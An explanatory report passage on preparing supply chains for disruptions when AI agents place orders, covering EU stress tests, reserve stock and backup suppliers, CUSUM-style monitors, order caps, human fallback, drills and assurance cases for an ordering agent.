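Public authorities have begun to require stress tests of supply chains, though not of the AI agents that place orders in them. Under the European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), the European Commission must run an EU-level test at least once every two years. The Commission chooses a sector, develops crisis scenarios for it and invites officials from every member state to take part in simulations. It must publish a report afterwards. Companies may take part if invited, but they don't have to.

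The act has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Eurovent's *Single market safeguards*. Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force* reports that the board that advises the Commission planned its first formal meeting for 4 June. The Commission does not appear to have published any test results under the act yet. The act excludes semiconductors, energy products and most medical goods, partly because other EU laws cover them. A scenario based on the closure of Hormuz could therefore include the loss of fertiliser but not of gas.

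The Commission can draw on *Supply chain stress tests for critical inputs* (Dumont and Varela-Irimia, 2024), which develops a proof of concept for testing how a sector's network of firms would withstand a shock to critical inputs. Varela-Irimia works at the Commission.

Two other European exercises in 2026 covered related problems. On 10 and 11 June, some 5,000 experts responded to a simulated cyberattack on rail and maritime networks, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). It tested how people and institutions respond to an attack on transport, not how firms reorder goods afterwards. The European Central Bank also ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, according to ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association. A reverse stress test starts from a bad outcome and asks which events could cause it. The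 ECB's test concerned banks, but a firm could similarly set the largest loss it can bear and look for the mildest disruption in which its agent would exceed that loss.

Official tests could reveal that too many firms are relying on the same backup supplier, which no firm can find out by itself. Suppose ten retailers each count on one supplier for 40 bottles a week, but it can make only 120. Each retailer's own test would show a comfortable survival time, although the supplier could serve only three of them in full. A joint test would expose the shortfall of 280 bottles a week, but under the EU's act, taking part would be voluntary.

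## What has to be in place before a disruption begins?

In the eight-week closure from the last section, the shampoo shops lost 180 sales even with the best possible decisions, because they had only 300 bottles and a backup supplier that could deliver 40 a week. To save those sales, they would have needed 180 more bottles in the stockroom when the closure began, or a backup that could deliver 22.5 more each week. They would have had to arrange either one beforehand, when it looked unnecessary.

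### Stock, a second supplier or reserved capacity

If the closure lasts 16 weeks instead of eight, the extra stock the shops need rises from 180 bottles to 660. The extra backup capacity they need rises much less, from 22.5 bottles a week to about 41, and can never exceed 60 because the shops sell only 60 bottles a week.

*On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies* (Tomlin, 2006) analyses this choice for a firm that buys one product from two suppliers, one unreliable and one reliable but more expensive. In the simplest version, the unreliable supplier has unlimited capacity when it is open, the reliable one can't increase its output at short notice, and the firm cares only about average cost. The firm should then pick a single strategy: hold stock, buy everything from the reliable supplier, or accept the losses.

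Which one is cheapest depends on how much of the time the unreliable supplier is open and on whether its closures are short and frequent or long and rare. Suppose it is closed 4% of the time. Storing a bottle costs 0.1 a week, the reliable supplier charges 0.3 more per bottle, and a lost sale costs 10, including customers who never come back. Average weekly costs are roughly:

| Strategy | Closed for 2 weeks in every 50 | Closed for 20 weeks in every 500 |
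|---|---|---|
| Hold enough stock to last through a closure | 20 | 200 |
| Buy everything from the reliable supplier | 30 | 30 |
| Accept the lost sales | 40 | 40 |

Holding stock is cheapest for short closures, because 200 bottles are enough. Long closures require 2,000 bottles, which sit in storage for nine years between closures, so the reliable supplier is cheaper. If a lost sale cost only 2, accepting the losses would cost 8 a week and be the best choice in both columns.

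Tomlin finds that it can be best to both hold stock and buy partly from the reliable supplier if the unreliable supplier has limited capacity or the firm is risk-averse. At least one of these conditions probably holds for most firms.

A firm can also reserve capacity that it uses only during a closure. This works if the reliable supplier can raise its output, and Tomlin finds that such a reserve is often part of the best plan and can cut costs significantly. But for a given share of time that the unreliable supplier is open, preparing in advance tends to be better when disruptions are rare. One likely reason is that rare closures are then also long, and a backup that can't replace the full volume leaves a backlog that grows every week. Even so, a modest reserve can be worth having, since the stylised models in *How Much Flexibility Does It Take to Mitigate Supply Chain Risks?* suggest that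 a firm needs only a small amount of flexibility.

The analysis depends on the second supplier being reliable. Two suppliers that ship through the same strait may both be cut off at once, and a backup that has promised the same bottles to ten retailers can't serve them all. Gieger and Metzger warn that companies whose agents use similar data and optimisation methods could all turn to the same suppliers, transport and stock. A contract that reserves capacity for one buyer is therefore worth more than a backup supplier's contact details, though the supplier will charge for it.

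The firm also needs to know how often closures happen, which it can't learn from its own record if they are rare. It can still work out how common they would have to be for each measure to pay. If the eight-week closure comes once in 30 years, saving 180 sales at 10 each is worth about 1.2 a week. Storing 180 more bottles costs 18 a week, so the shops should accept the loss. Storage would pay only if a lost sale cost more than about 150, as it might for a medicine.

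Tuck School of Business' *Strengthening the Weakest Link* describes a costly shortage of this kind at the drug company Genzyme, which ran short of two key products after a supplier introduced a virus into one of its plants. It also describes research by Tomlin and colleagues on another option, in which the buyer works with its existing supplier to improve the supplier's reliability.

A firm must also decide where to keep its reserves. Hopp and Yin concluded in a 2006 analysis, cited in the review chapter *Managing Disruptions to Supply Chains*, that the more severe a potential disruption is, the closer reserves of stock and capacity should be to its source. Extra stock helps only if customers still want the product. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Short-term, agile planning proved to be best approach* notes that most manufacturers prepare by holding extra inventory, but that demand for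 some firms' products fell sharply in the pandemic.

The ordering agent could undo all of this if its training rewards a lean policy. The firm has to set the reserve as a fixed minimum that the agent can't lower, and leave it out of the stock figure the agent uses for ordinary weeks. Otherwise the agent may use up the reserve in a busy week and have nothing left when the road closes. The firm also has to guarantee the second supplier a minimum share of orders. Buying five bottles a week from it at a premium of 0.3 costs the shops 1.5 a week, but it lets them find out early if the supplier stops delivering.

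### Noticing the disruption

Reserve capacity is useful only if someone uses it in time. In the eight-week closure, the shops lost 40 sales for each week of delay in using the backup. An automatic monitor can shorten the delay by comparing what happens with what the firm expected.

The most obvious monitor records how long each delivery took and raises an alarm when the times grow. It can miss the disruptions it is meant to detect, because a closed road stops deliveries and so produces no new delivery times. The monitor also has to track how long ago undelivered orders were placed.

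For demand, planning software has long included a simple check. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes the tracking signal:

tracking signal = sum of forecast errors ÷ average size of an error

In ordinary weeks, errors above and below the forecast mostly cancel out, so the signal stays near zero. Suppose forecasts for the shampoo are normally wrong by 10 bottles on average, and sales then run 15 above the forecast every week. By the third week the errors add up to 45. If the average error is still set at 10, the signal is 4.5, and a firm with a limit of 4 would get a warning even though no single week looked alarming.

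Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, use a more careful version of this idea, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. They first collect errors from a normal period to learn the usual average and spread. After k new errors, the monitor calculates

S(k) = sum of the k new errors − k × (average error in the normal period)

D(k) = largest value of |S(k) − S(i)| for any i from 0 to k

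The monitor raises an alarm when D(k) passes a threshold, which depends on the normal spread and the false-alarm rate the firm will accept. It compares S(k) with every earlier value so that it can measure from the point where the change began.

The same arithmetic works for lead times. If deliveries normally arrive within about two days of the forecast date and then start arriving three days late, the sum grows by three with each delivery. A threshold of 10 days triggers an alarm at the fourth late delivery, and a threshold of 5 days at the second. Grundy and colleagues also monitor squared errors to detect when forecasts have become less precise, even if they are still right on average. They demonstrate the method on Royal Mail parcel volumes and hospital admissions.

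A forecast that adapts quickly can hide a change from the monitor. In one example, the forecast carries a fixed share of the latest departure from average into the next period. If that share is 80%, a lasting jump of 100 bottles produces one error of 100 and then errors of only 20. It is reasonable for the monitor to raise no alarm once the forecast is accurate again, but an accurate forecast doesn't mean that the business is healthy. The shops that recorded sales of 60 bottles a week while customers wanted 100 had no forecast errors. A monitor of their forecasts would have raised no alarm, so the firm should also watch for empty shelves.

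Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it faster but causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal weeks. That is about five false alarms per supplier in ten years, but about 1,000 for a firm with 200 suppliers, or two every week. If each supplier closes once in 30 years, the firm will also see about 67 real closures in those ten years, so only about one alarm in 17 is real. After dismissing so many false alarms, a planner may well dismiss a real one.

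The firm can wait for further evidence:

| Alarm after | False alarms in ten years, 200 suppliers | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual week | 1,040 | Week 1 |
| Two unusual weeks in a row | 10 | Week 2 |
| Three unusual weeks in a row | 0.1 | Week 3 |

These figures assume that unusual weeks occur independently. Bad weather can make several deliveries late in a row, so false alarms would fall less steeply in practice.

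Whether to wait for a second unusual week before raising the alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. At 10 per lost sale, a week's delay costs the shops 400 per closure, or about 133 over ten years at one closure every 30 years. Waiting avoids about five false alarms in those ten years, so the faster alarm is better if responding to a false one costs less than about 26. A phone call to the wholesaler might cost that little, but an emergency air shipment would cost far more. It therefore makes sense to let a sensitive alarm trigger a phone call and reserve expensive responses for a stricter one.

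A monitor can learn from normal data alone, which is useful when there are no examples of the next disruption. *Disruption Detection for a Cognitive Digital Supply Chain Twin* (2023) trains a neural network to compress and reproduce 13 measurements, including queue lengths and lead times, from a simulated supply chain in normal operation. The network reproduces disrupted data badly, and a second program raises an alarm when the network's errors leave their normal range. Making the second program more sensitive shortened the average delay before an alarm but produced more false alarms.

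The tests were fairly easy. Each disruption lasted 30 to 60 days and either stopped one stage completely or doubled demand. A supplier that starts filling only 60% of each order without notice would probably take longer to detect.

Adding more alarm rules makes a monitor more sensitive but also makes false alarms much more frequent, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. *Using SPC to measure a national supermarket chain's suppliers' performance* studied 12 suppliers over 77 weeks and found that neither control charts nor descriptive statistics were enough by themselves. It recommended combining them.

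Missing data should count as a warning too. An example software requirement from arc42 blocks automatic ordering recommendations for a region when its sales and inventory data are more than 24 hours old. Without a rule like this, an agent could keep placing orders based on last week's figures after a warehouse has lost its connection. However, an ordinary network fault would also stop the orders.

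### Limits on what the agent may order

A guardrail is a fixed limit on what an agent may do, and it works even if no monitor notices a problem. Long and colleagues found that a spending cap lowered total costs in the Beer Game by between 3% and 41%, depending on the model. But a limit based on normal demand applies equally to panic orders and sensible ones.

Policy B, which ignores undelivered bottles, leaves the shops with 1,500 too many after a six-week closure. A limit of 200 bottles per order reduces that excess to 500. In another hypothetical case, the authorities announce an eight-week closure two weeks ahead. The shops have 300 bottles, will need 800, and have no backup supplier. With two orders left before the closure, the same limit lets them add only 200 bottles to their normal orders, so they lose 300 sales they could have made without it.

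A better design limits the total of stock and open orders, less unfilled customer orders. That figure is 300 in a normal week.

| Limit | Excess after policy B's panic | Extra bottles allowed before the announced closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 500 (all that the shops need) |
| 200 bottles per order | 500 | 200 |
| 400 bottles in total | 100 | 100 |
| 400 in total, or 800 once a planner confirms an announced closure | 100 | 500 |

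The last limit does well in both situations because it changes only under a stated condition. That condition must not depend on the agent's own behaviour. For example, a rule that lets each order be up to twice the previous one would never stop Policy B, whose orders during the closure are 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600. Sales are also a poor basis during hoarding, when they rise for reasons that won't last. A notice from a port authority or a supplier's written confirmation is much safer, and the higher limit should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

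If the announced closure never happens, the shops can stop ordering and sell the extra 500 bottles over five weeks, which costs about 150 in storage. If it does happen, those bottles prevent 5,000 in lost sales. Stocking up would therefore pay even if only one such warning in 30 came true. It is less worthwhile for fresh food, which spoils, or if other buyers stock up on the same warning.

A limit on total stock and orders also relies on accurate order records. In the earlier example, the software still counted 600 cancelled bottles. The shops needed to order 700, but a limit of 400 would have allowed them only 200. Someone must be able to correct such errors quickly.

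Guardrails can restrict more than quantities. A firm might let an agent choose between approved suppliers but not sign with a new one, or lock in a freight rate for one week but not four. The head of Mercury, a medical shipping company, told TechTarget that it had made its AI tools more reliable by limiting what they are allowed to do. But every extra limit produces exceptions that a person has to review, and a firm with 10,000 products can soon have more than its planners can read.

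### Handing over the orders

The firm needs a fallback, which is a rule or person that takes over ordering when an alarm or a guardrail stops the agent. Customers keep buying during that time, so if the firm freezes ordering for three weeks, the shops will be short 300 bottles about one lead time later.

The order-up-to rule is a natural choice because a planner can read and correct every number in it. But those numbers have to be accurate. If deliveries now take five weeks and the rule still assumes two, customers will wait every week. The handover plan has to specify who estimates the new lead time, who enters it and how often they revise it.

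The plan should also name the person who can stop the agent, and a deputy for nights and holidays. *Technology-Enabled Fuel Supply Chain Resilience* (2026) shows how much working hours can matter in its model of a system that alerts staff when fuel depots need new supplies. Under the old manual procedure, the total delay was about 74 hours. When the depots reported their deliveries at 20:00, the system sent alerts at once, but staff didn't act on them until the next working morning, so the delay fell only to 55 hours. Adding a second report at 11:00 cut it to 46.5 hours.

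Transport made up 45% of the original delay, or about 33 hours, and no information system could shorten that part. The paper estimates that reducing the total delay to nearly 33 hours would require continuous recording and staff on call around the clock. These are modelled results for routine supply, but an agent that detects a closure on a Friday night would face the same wait until Monday.

These delays add up. Suppose the monitor takes two weeks to raise an alarm, managers take one week to decide, and the backup needs two weeks to make its first delivery. That delivery arrives after five weeks, but the 300 bottles last only three, so the shops lose 200 sales. Giving one person authority to call the backup as soon as the alarm is raised would save 100 of those sales, but the firm would have to accept that this person will sometimes be wrong.

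The firm also has to deal with the agent's open orders. If a new rule leaves them out, the firm will order the same goods twice, and if the rule counts cancelled orders, the firm will buy too little. For each open order, somebody has to ask the supplier whether it still stands and decide whether to keep, change or cancel it. This is quick with one wholesaler but slow with hundreds of suppliers, so the firm should decide in advance which products come first. Knowing the cancellation terms beforehand also helps, since a supplier may charge for goods it has already made.

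Promises to customers raise a similar problem. *Optimal Reactive Operation of General Topology Supply Chain and Manufacturing Networks* (2024) uses an optimisation program to replan a simulated network after a disruption. The program cancels large customer orders in the first half of the period, because there is too little material and long delays would cost more. It delays, but does not cancel, orders due in the middle of the period, because the wait for supplies is shorter by then. The firm knows these decisions as soon as the disruption starts, so it has time to tell customers and negotiate. An ordinary order-up-to rule has no term for cancelling or delaying customer orders, so a person or a planning program must make those decisions.

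Finally, someone has to decide when the agent may start again. Even after the road reopens, the agent's inputs will include a long backlog and unusual sales, and an agent that has never restarted from such a state may order badly.

### How well people do as the fallback

People often change automated orders even in normal times. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) studied 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets and found that managers consistently changed the automated orders. In a field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushing to place ones it hadn't recommended.

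The financial results are mixed. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found in an experiment at a car parts retailer that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the overrides raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where past data is probably a poorer guide. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment at a spare parts chain, where letting merchants adjust the forecasts that went into the ordering algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

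The two experiments didn't compare the methods directly, but together they suggest that people do better by supplying information than by overruling the result. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) similarly concluded from the first experiment that the firm should extract what its buyers know and let the algorithm use it. In a closure, a planner might learn that deliveries will take 12 weeks and enter that figure, and a formula would then calculate the order.

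Human judgement might seem better suited than an algorithm to handling a disruption. According to research cited in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), human adjustments can improve a forecast when the algorithm is deficient or the person has important information that the algorithm lacks. Both conditions are likely in a disruption such as a road closure.

The most direct field evidence, however, suggests that planners' changes to the software's settings made products less available during a disruption. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, studied 28 products at one warehouse of a European online grocer during 2020. The grocer's software used an order-up-to rule, and planners could change the reserve it added for uncertain demand. When the researchers simulated the year without the planners' changes, products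 were available on 10.6% more days, with about the same average stock. In data on 17 products from before the pandemic, the planners' changes had made no significant difference to availability.

The planners had tended to order more than the rule suggested, so they seem to have added stock at the wrong times. Wang and colleagues partly blame a lack of spare time among the planners and the developers who could have improved the software.

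A small change to the rule did even better. The original based its reserve on forecast errors from the last 30 days. The researchers replaced this with a formula that gives more weight to the latest error:

new variance = (1 − β) × old variance + β × (latest error)²

With β at 0.5, a single error of 50 bottles raises the estimated standard deviation from 10 to 36, and the reserve grows in proportion. Availability was 16.2% higher than with the planners' changes. An agent could fall back on this simple rule when demand becomes erratic, although a single unusual week would also inflate the reserve.

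The study has limits that matter for a closure. The researchers had to infer the software's original rule. Lead times also didn't change at this grocer, and the simulation assumes that suppliers would have filled the same share of an order of any size, so the results are evidence about volatile demand with fairly dependable deliveries. They don't show how a planner would compare with a rule when the wholesaler has cancelled its orders and the only way to find out is to phone. Field evidence on that case seems to be lacking.

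Overrides by many people at once can also make a shortage worse. According to the trade magazine Modern Materials Handling, 58% of retailers in a study of the pandemic said they had needed a high degree of manual intervention. Store managers who saw a product selling fast placed special orders to get ahead of demand. When many stores did this, the distribution centre ran out, and its planner increased the orders already open with suppliers. Each person acted sensibly on what they could see, but together they produced a bullwhip effect.

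The opposite mistake happens too. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines perishable products at an upmarket European supermarket chain. Staff ordered less than the system proposed about 15% of the time when a product hadn't recently run out, and 21% of the time after a stockout. The researchers explain that staff mistake the low sales from an empty shelf for low demand, and their cuts make another stockout more likely. In simulations with further data, blocking such cuts after a recent stockout reduced new stockouts while slightly increasing stock. So the people who take over from an agent may need guardrails too.

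Planners may also get worse at ordering when an agent does it for them. An SAP executive told TechTarget that human involvement is now more about approval than hands-on intervention. Planners who only approve orders don't practice calculating them. With one long disruption every 3.7 years, they may also go through a whole job without handling a closure. The studies above all measured people who still worked with orders regularly, so they may overstate how well a planner would do after two years of only approving orders. No one appears to have measured how much ordering skill planners lose this way.

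Planners can preserve the skill by ordering a small, changing sample of products themselves each week, without first seeing the agent's proposal. If they manage 1% of the products and, like the merchants in the 2020 experiment, earn 5.77% less on them, the firm loses about 0.06% of its total profit. The firm can also use the results to compare its planners with its agent regularly.

### Drills

A drill tests the whole arrangement, including the people. The firm copies its current stock and open orders into a simulator, announces a closure, switches off the agent in the copy and asks the planners on duty to take over. Real orders continue. An observer records how long it takes to raise the alarm, reach someone with authority, list the open orders and place the first order with the backup. The simulator then runs the remaining weeks twice, once with the planners' orders and once with the plain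 order-up-to rule. If the planners do worse than the rule, the firm should change the plan or train them.

Some steps need a real test. Ordering 20 bottles from the backup supplier at short notice will show whether the account is still open and how long delivery takes, but not whether the supplier could deliver 40 a week while its other customers are asking for the same. Some drills should start on a weekend or while the usual decision-maker is away, and some should begin with a false alarm so that staff practise standing down as well as responding.

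Drills can include deliberate errors in the data. The fuel supply study did something similar by feeding 30 designed errors into its new information system. The system caught 24, and a reconstruction of an earlier version caught seven. Three of the 30 error types didn't apply to both versions, which explains part of the gap. On the other 27, the new system caught 21 and the reconstruction caught seven.

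Neither version caught wrong values that agreed with all the other records. For example, the wholesaler may have cancelled an order that every file at the shops still lists as open. No check of the shops' own data will find this error, so a drill should include one like it and test whether anybody calls the wholesaler.

Two full-day drills a year for four people take eight working days of staff time, plus the time to maintain the simulator. For a firm whose agent orders only shampoo, that may cost more than the closures. A firm with 10,000 products can rehearse a few closures that would affect many products at once, such as the loss of a port, and use the same handover plan for the rest, rather than run a drill for each product.

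## What can an operator claim before putting an agent in charge?

Before an agent starts ordering without approval, someone at the firm has to take responsibility for it. The firm can often support the claim that losses in a disruption of a stated kind and length will stay below a stated amount, even if the agent orders badly. Nobody can support the broader claim that the agent will cope with disruptions in general.

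### The argument for preparation

The case for relying on preparation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Normal operation contains few or no disruptions of the kind that matters.
2. An agent's behaviour in normal operation does not determine its behaviour in a disruption.
3. The firm has to decide whether to rely on the agent before the disruption happens.
4. So the evidence has to come from deliberate tests, and from measures that limit the loss when the agent is wrong.

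Normal operation includes some kinds of disruption but not others. A shop that recorded a storm in each of the past ten years can learn from those records how its agent handles storms, but if it had no long closure in that time, it has no example of how the agent responds to one.

The clearest support for the second premise comes from policies A and B, which placed the same orders in every normal week but very different ones in a closure. Results from normal weeks may still be a useful guide to how some agents will act in a closure, but a firm needs a reason to think so that doesn't come from the normal weeks themselves.

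The conclusion includes limits on losses as well as tests, because reserve stock still helps if the simulator was wrong about closures.

But this argument is too strong, because knowing how a policy works can also support a claim about conditions that nobody has recorded or tested.

### Where extrapolation holds

Suppose every order arrives within L weeks and customers never want more than d bottles a week. Under the order-up-to rule, everything the shampoo shops count in their stock position on a Monday reaches the shelves within L weeks. By the end of the week in which the last of it arrives, customers have asked for at most (L + 1) × d bottles. So, at the end of any week,

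shelf stock − unfilled orders ≥ target − (L + 1) × d

With a target of 360, a lead time of at most two weeks and sales of at most 120 a week, the right-hand side is zero, so no customer is left waiting at the end of a week. This holds for every sequence of busy weeks and late lorries within those limits, including sequences that have never happened. The firm only has to check that the software follows the rule and that the limits are realistic. If the wholesaler cancels an order, the proof no longer applies, because some of the bottles counted in the stock position will never arrive.

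The same guarantee can apply to a trained network. If the network sets only the target, as DeepStock's does, a firm could require that target to be at least 360. The network might then order too much, but within the same limits it could not leave customers waiting. The training penalty that Maggiar and colleagues use does not provide this guarantee.

The formula also limits what counts as a "small change". At a target of 360, sales can rise from 100 bottles a week to 120 without leaving anyone waiting. But if the lead time grows from two weeks to three, the guarantee covers sales of only 90 bottles a week, which is less than the shops already sell.

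For a network without this structure, an operator can reasonably extrapolate a short way in one known quantity, provided orders still have the same effect. In the Beer Game, the gains from further training held when demand doubled, a change the training had not included. But the imitation policy DAgger-B did badly once the pattern of demand changed. The operator should therefore test somewhat beyond the range it intends to claim.

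### Objections

**Capable models can reason about new events.** Firms hire managers for their general judgement, without requiring experience of every kind of crisis. Similar trust might be justified for a language model that can reason about ports, contracts and wars, and more trust as models improve.

Two of the four models tested in STOCKTAKE beat a simple rule on average, and later models may do better. But even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell a false alarm from a real closure in the first week. Deb and Krishnan's rules also let the agent buy only from suppliers it has a live contract with, so an agent that correctly sees the need for another supplier can't order from one that week unless it already has a contract.

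Good judgement also needs evidence of its own, so better models change which tests are useful but don't remove the need for them.

**Agents can learn during the disruption.** A long disruption produces plenty of data, so an agent that updates weekly might soon adapt. This is plausible for disruptions like the Red Sea diversions, which have lasted for years. Instacart also recovered much of the performance it lost in early 2020, but that took months and required changes by its staff.

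The early weeks of a disruption are the problem, because the agent has not yet learned from it. If an order normally takes five weeks to arrive, the buyer may not learn what happened to it until week six, and by then three weeks' worth of stock has run out. The firm needs enough stock, or another source of supply, to last while the agent learns. Retraining the agent on the disruption also produces a new version that nobody has tested.

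Human planners may do worse, as the online grocer's planners apparently did in 2020. A firm that has never tested its planners in a closure has no good reason to assume that handing over to them is safe.

The fallback needs the same evidence as the agent, so the argument for preparation doesn't favour people over agents. If a written rule does better than the planners in drills, the rule should take over, and the planners should supply the lead time it uses. If the agent does better than both in some class of disruption, it should stay in charge there, with limits on its losses.

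**Tests only cover what someone imagined.** The most costly event may be one that nobody thought to simulate, so a firm that has passed many tests may overestimate its safety. Software can widen the range of scenarios. *Polyscene* (2026) applies automated scenario planning to parts and oil shipped through Suez, Panama, Baltimore and Hormuz. It starts from actions described in the risk literature before 2021 instead of a list of known events, and covers incidents from 2021 to the start of 2026. This reduces hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it, because its thresholds come from the Ever Given grounding, when canal traffic fell to 24% of its baseline. The period covered also ends two months before the war that closed Hormuz.

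Sorting tests by effect, as Ford's risk analysis did, probably helps more than sorting them by cause. Deliveries can stop, come late or fall short, and there are far fewer such effects than causes, although the effects can combine in many ways. Limits on loss also cover some unimagined events, since a four-week reserve lasts four weeks whatever has stopped the deliveries. But some events, such as a fire in the storeroom, can destroy the protection itself. The objection is therefore partly right, and a firm should not claim anything about effects it hasn't tested.

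Preparation costs money every year, and in most years it brings no visible benefit. A competitor that skips it can charge less, and if closures are rare enough, the lean policy is cheaper overall.

This is consistent with the argument, which is about what a firm may claim, not how much it should spend. A firm can decide to bear a large loss and say so openly, but it can't skip the reserve and the tests and then claim that the loss would be small. Some preparations, such as capping orders or naming a person who can stop the agent, are also cheap.

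### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the danger is injury or death. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI systems with physical bodies, recommends that the main claim identify the system's version, tasks, operating conditions and authority, and the risk its owner accepts. The case should also state which changes would require the owner to restrict the system or check it again.

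An agent's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which it may act alone. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formally defines it to include the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about and the properties that must hold in every run. An envelope is only useful if the firm notices when conditions fall outside it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore describes claims that combine an envelope with a way to detect departures from it and a safe response, such as halting, running in a reduced mode or handing over to a person.

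An assurance case is harder to keep valid for an AI agent. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system and changes that people manage. Neither assumption is safe for an AI agent. For instance, a vendor might replace the language model overnight. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example in which a company, RobotCorp, assures its own configuration of an agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp lists the agent, as supplied, as something it relies on but does not assure.

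Evidence from other deployments is also weaker than a vendor might suggest. Under the method in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), evidence about an agent in one deployment does not carry over to another. An agent that coped with a closure at one factory may have had different suppliers, stock and permissions there. Different kinds of evidence can also share a weakness. For example, a simulation and a drill will both be wrong if they assume that the backup supplier can deliver 50 units a week and it can't.

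### A short case for a pump factory

A hypothetical factory builds at most 100 pumps a week and earns €500 on each. It buys the parts for each pump as a €100 kit. One supplier delivers kits every Monday, about five weeks after the order. The agent, a trained ordering policy, decides how many to buy. The storeroom holds a reserve of 400 kits that the agent can neither use nor count as stock. A backup supplier has agreed to keep capacity free for 50 kits a week, with the first delivery two weeks after a call.

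The main claim is that no single disruption from the tested classes will cost the factory more than €140,000 while version 12 of the agent is in charge.

| Line of the case | What the factory claims | Evidence | Does it rest on judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The agent orders only from the approved supplier, while the factory builds 80 to 100 pumps a week, kits take four to six weeks and stock data are less than a day old. Its stock and open orders never exceed 1,000 kits. | Simulated runs across these ranges, and attempts to make the software exceed the limit | No |
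| No deliveries for up to eight weeks | At most 200 pumps lost (€100,000) | Stock count, contracts with both suppliers, 500 simulated closures | Yes: the backup may not deliver in full when its other customers also need kits |
| Deliveries up to four weeks late | No pumps lost | Stock count, simulated delays | No |
| Demand for the pump ends | At most 1,400 unused kits (€140,000) | Software limit, stock count | No |
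| Supplier rations its kits | No claim; the fallback takes over | None | Not applicable |
| Time to stop the agent | One working day after the alarm, which sounds on the third Monday without a delivery | Four drills, the slowest of which took six hours | Yes: four drills are too few |
| Fallback | An order-up-to rule, using a lead time that a planner enters after phoning the supplier about every open order | The same simulations and drills | Yes: the planner has to estimate the lead time |
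| Conditions that void the claim | A new version of the agent, the end of either contract, a reserve below 400 kits, conditions outside the envelope, or a loss above its limit | Weekly automatic check, record of changes | Yes: the list may be incomplete |

The €100,000 limit holds even if the agent makes bad decisions. Suppose the agent's own stock has run out when deliveries stop, and it never calls the backup. The reserve lasts four weeks. The alarm sounds at the start of week three, a planner calls the backup, and its kits arrive from week five. Over eight weeks the factory needs 800 kits. It gets 400 from the reserve and 200 from the backup (50 a week for four weeks), so it loses 200 pumps.

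The operator can then test whether the agent improves on that limit. If it calls the backup on the first Monday without a delivery, kits arrive from week three and the factory loses only 100 pumps. An agent that does this reliably in the simulated closures could stay in charge longer before the planner takes over.

The choice of eight weeks is a judgement, since nobody can guarantee that a closure will end by then. The factory loses another 50 pumps, or €25,000, with every further week, so a closure of 20 weeks would cost €400,000. The limit also assumes that the main supplier sends its held orders as soon as the route reopens. If it has cancelled them, new kits take another five weeks, and the factory loses 250 more pumps. The contract with the main supplier is therefore part of the evidence.

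A reviewer should look for facts that would defeat each line. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording them, with questions about what the problem affects, why it matters, who reviews it, when and where it could arise, and how the owner would detect or reduce it. For the backup supplier, the reviewer might record that the closure would send other buyers there too, and that the operator could detect this beforehand only by getting a written commitment or checking the supplier's order book. The reviewer might also record that receiving only half the promised supply would raise the loss from 200 pumps to 300.

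Four drills without a failure are also weak evidence, because by the earlier formula for a run of successes they are consistent with a procedure that fails up to 53% of the time. The factory can hold more drills or admit that this line depends mostly on its confidence in the staff.

If storage costs €25 per kit a year and the backup charges €10,000 a year for its promise, the preparation costs €20,000 annually. Without the reserve and the backup, the factory could lose 800 pumps, or €400,000, in the eight-week closure. Together, the reserve and the backup save €300,000 per closure, so they pay for themselves if such closures happen more often than once in 15 years. Managers who think closures are rarer could drop both and raise the limit in the case to €400,000, but they would then have to decide whether the factory could survive that loss.

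### UL 4600 and NIST

The closest model in an existing standard is UL 4600, which covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision and requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. In UL's example, the developer must argue credibly that the vehicle will detect relevant objects within its operational design domain (which corresponds to an operating envelope), but may choose any sensors to do it.

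This approach suits ordering agents because it doesn't depend on one kind of technology. However, UL explains that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so the owner would still have to choose a figure such as €140,000. Its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", according to the text ANSI quotes, and design teams should add to its lists of things to consider. The third edition also includes requirements for the safety case after an incident, according to UL Standards & Engagement. A factory could apply that idea by suspending its claim after every real disruption until someone has compared the loss with the limit.

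The scope clause of UL 4600, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, refers to vehicles, and the dangers the standard addresses are mainly physical. A firm can borrow the method for an ordering agent but shouldn't present the result as compliance.

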